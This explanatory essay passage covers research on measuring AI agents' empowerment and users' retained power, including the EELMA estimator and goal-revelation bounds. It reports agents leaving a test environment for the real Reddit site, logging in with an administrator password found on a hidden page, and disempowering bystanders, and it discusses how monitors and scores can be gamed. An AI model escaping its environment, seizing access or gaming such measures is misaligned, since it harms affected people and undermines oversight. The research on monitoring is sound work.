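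Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power in general, but say that their method avoids this risk because it focuses on collaboration between humans and AI. That is plausible for a program that completes lines of code, but the research example shows that a more capable assistant's power can grow even if its objective includes only the human's power.

### Measuring language-model agents

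Watching for such growth requires measuring it in systems that act through text. Song and colleagues estimate an agent's effective empowerment from records of what it saw and did. For each step, they pick a later observation at random, choosing nearer ones more often, and measure how much the agent's action helps predict it.

Text makes this hard because one state can have many descriptions, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". A method that counts each description as a separate state gives poor estimates. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, first uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together. It then learns two scores contrastively, as Myers and colleagues did. One score uses the present observation o and the action a to judge how likely a later observation o* is, and the other uses only o. Subtracting the second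 from the first gives approximately

log [P(o* | o, a) / P(o* | o)],

and the average of this quantity is the mutual information between action and future, given the present.

The researchers tested EELMA on two puzzles where they could calculate the true empowerment, a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi. The rank correlations between estimated and true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions in the grid world, the typical error was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA.

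Agents with more effective empowerment tended to earn more reward in these puzzles. When the agents were no longer told to reason in writing before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. On WebArena, a set of copies of real websites, empowerment and reward rose together in three of four areas, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth area, online shopping, showed no clear relation. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already reach the right pages there and that their reasoning about prices limited their reward. Across all of WebArena the correlation was only 0.39, but this was higher than for measures based only on how varied an agent's behaviour is.

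The estimate's failures show that it measures how much an agent's actions influence what it sees next, even when they don't help with the task. In a test of customer service for a shop, smaller models scored higher than a better model because they invented invalid commands and got many different error messages back. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model left the test environment for the real website in 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment while it failed its tasks. That higher score is a mistake if empowerment is supposed to measure competence, but it looks more like a correct alarm to someone watching for agents that go where they shouldn't.

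Song and colleagues tested that second use on a website where the agent had to find an administrator's username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09, which is negative because of the approximation. Most of the effect came from the password, and the difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant. So a monitor might flag a login as important without a list of forbidden actions.

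Such a monitor would still not show whether the agent had gained options by taking them from someone else. An agent that logs in might score the same as one that logs in and changes the password, even though the second has locked out the owner. Effective empowerment also depends on what agents usually do, so an agent that gains access but doesn't use it may not stand out. Song and colleagues add that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. The website and customer-service tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so they provide little evidence of how well the estimate works on the strongest agents of late 2026.

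### What users' records can show

A company could instead measure how much power its users keep. The lower bound on goal revelation that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give for overlapping goals needs only two figures from records of use. One is P̄, the share of sessions in which users get what they came for. The other is K̄, the average number of goals on the list that a session satisfies, intended or not. With N goals, all equally likely,

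goal revelation ≥ P̄ log₂(P̄ / q) + (1 − P̄) log₂((1 − P̄) / (1 − q)), where q = K̄/N.

Here q is the success rate that luck alone would give. Suppose a website supports ten tasks and an average session completes one, so q is 0.1. If users complete the task they came for 70% of the time, the bound is 1.49 bits. If their success rate falls to 40% after an AI system takes over the site, the bound falls to 0.45 bits. The company can calculate the bound without knowing what users would have done with other goals, which it would need to know to measure individual power.

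The bound, like goal revelation itself, can be just as high when an interface always does the wrong thing, so anyone using the bound has to check that P̄ is greater than q.

A more serious problem is that records contain only the goals people still pursue. In the partial capture, B can make a box or leave the bench bare. If B keeps trying for all four outcomes equally often, P̄ is ½, q is ¼ and the bound is 0.21 bits, down from 2. If B gives up on stools and shelves, every session succeeds and the formula gives 2 bits again, although B has regained nothing. The formula assumes that all four goals are equally likely, so the bound no longer holds, but a company that doesn't check this assumption would report a full recovery. The company could avoid this error by giving every original goal equal weight and asking some people to attempt the abandoned ones.

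### When the estimate becomes the target

Calculating the measures exactly takes a lot of computation. Heitzig and Potham work backwards from the end of every possible course of events, and leave faster algorithms to a later paper. A grid of five by five cells with three agents and five identical boxes already has about 363 million arrangements, without counting the agents' possible goals. Ellis and colleagues instead measure how predictable a piece of text is, and Song and colleagues learn from a sample of what happened. Both shortcuts are practical, but each can reward things that have little to do with control, such as the error messages.

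An assistant's wrong assumptions about people can also change what it does. If the board-cutting robot believes a person is wrong 49% of the time when the true figure is 10%, it obeys at once and makes wrong cuts about eight times as often as it would with the correct figure. Ellis and colleagues' assistant uses a language model to estimate what people usually write, so a programmer with an unusual plan may get confident suggestions for a conventional one. They tested it only on competition problems and expect ordinary software to need a better model of what people write.

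Third parties are easy to leave out because an assistant may never observe them. Yang and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for one manager, and a coding assistant whose changes to shared infrastructure break other developers' work. In their grid experiments, many assistants disempowered even a visible bystander. A measure of aggregate power would include third parties only if someone had put them in the model.

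Soft maximisation is Heitzig and Potham's main protection against acting on errors like these, and how much it protects depends on β_r. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good, but a mistake in the model makes a harmful one look 10 bits better than the rest. The system chooses the harmful action about half the time with β_r = 1, nearly always with β_r = 2, and about 3% of the time with β_r = ½. But lowering β_r also makes the system less likely to choose actions that really are better. With β_r = ½, it chooses an action that is 1 bit better than another only 1.4 times as often as the other.

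Ruiz-Serra and colleagues would keep their bound out of training, because rewarding a system for its score on a measure makes the measure less reliable. Developers would also have to avoid training many versions of an assistant and releasing the one that scores best on the users' records, because that selects for the score even though no version was trained on it.
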